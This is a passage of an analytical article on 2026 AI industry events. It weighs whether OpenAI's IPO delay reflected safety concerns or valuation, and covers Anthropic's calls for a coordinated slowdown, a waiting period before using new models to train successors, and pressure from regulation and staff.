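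Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to help train the next ones. On its own, Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days, according to a New York Post report relayed by AiSeek. A lab that fears losing the race has a reason to accept a much longer wait only if its rivals must accept it too.

### Why OpenAI put off its IPO

In an interview on 11 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad moment to go public. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that he also said the company had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments, and felt no pressure to list. Days earlier, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had set off a wave of public concern.

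Reports in June had given different reasons for waiting to list. OpenAI had just filed its first IPO papers confidentially and was already thinking of waiting until 2027. Dina reported that Altman had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Other reports mentioned unsettled markets.

The timing favours the financial explanation, because OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 three months before Altman publicly tied the delay to safety. OpenAI then sought private money as a bridge to an IPO and lowered its asking price when AI shares fell, which is also consistent with a financial motive.

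But price alone doesn't fully explain the delay. By September investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, more than Altman had reportedly wanted in June, and it still didn't list. OpenAI may have raised its target, since it then believed it was worth $1.5 trillion, or safety concerns may have given it another reason to wait.

OpenAI's products offer little support for Altman's claim that it postponed its IPO for safety reasons. On 10 September, the day before the interview, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks that used its new GPT-6 Astra model. The launch doesn't disprove his claim, because a company could reasonably keep selling products while it postponed an IPO for safety, but it does mean that the postponement didn't signal a general slowdown.

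The two explanations also overlap, because investors who are frightened by news about AI safety will pay less for an AI company's shares. Valuation probably explains why the delay began, and safety may have lengthened it. OpenAI's choice in 2027 will be a better test. Anthropic's shares closed on 3 December about 46% above their offer price. If investors would pay as eagerly for OpenAI but it still stayed private, Altman's explanation would look stronger.

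### What else changed at the same time

Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was still private. In June 2026 it asked labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Amodei repeated the call in September. These positions explain the November delay at least as well as anything that happened at the IPO.

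Altman and Musk, who lead other labs, both backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). In September one of the three led a listed company, another was about to list his, and the third had just decided to wait. If all their labs had slowed down afterwards, ownership would be an unlikely cause. But in November Altman was still describing a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and a strong new model from any rival could end the restraint at every lab at once.

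Regulation also affects both listed and private labs. California now requires safety frameworks from both, so any framework xAI publishes may be due more to state law than to SpaceX's shareholders. In his essay, Amodei also asked Congress for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. A company that expects such rules, or hopes to shape them, has a reason to show restraint beforehand.

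Staff can push labs in either direction. Coxon's resignation embarrassed Anthropic weeks before it published its prospectus, and a lab that needs scarce researchers can't ignore their views on safety. But employees who own shares may lose money from a delay they favor as researchers, and it's hard for outsiders to tell which matters more to them.

Above all, there is very little data. By 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days. It had not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company, so its managers had not had to choose between finishing a safety test and meeting analysts' forecasts.
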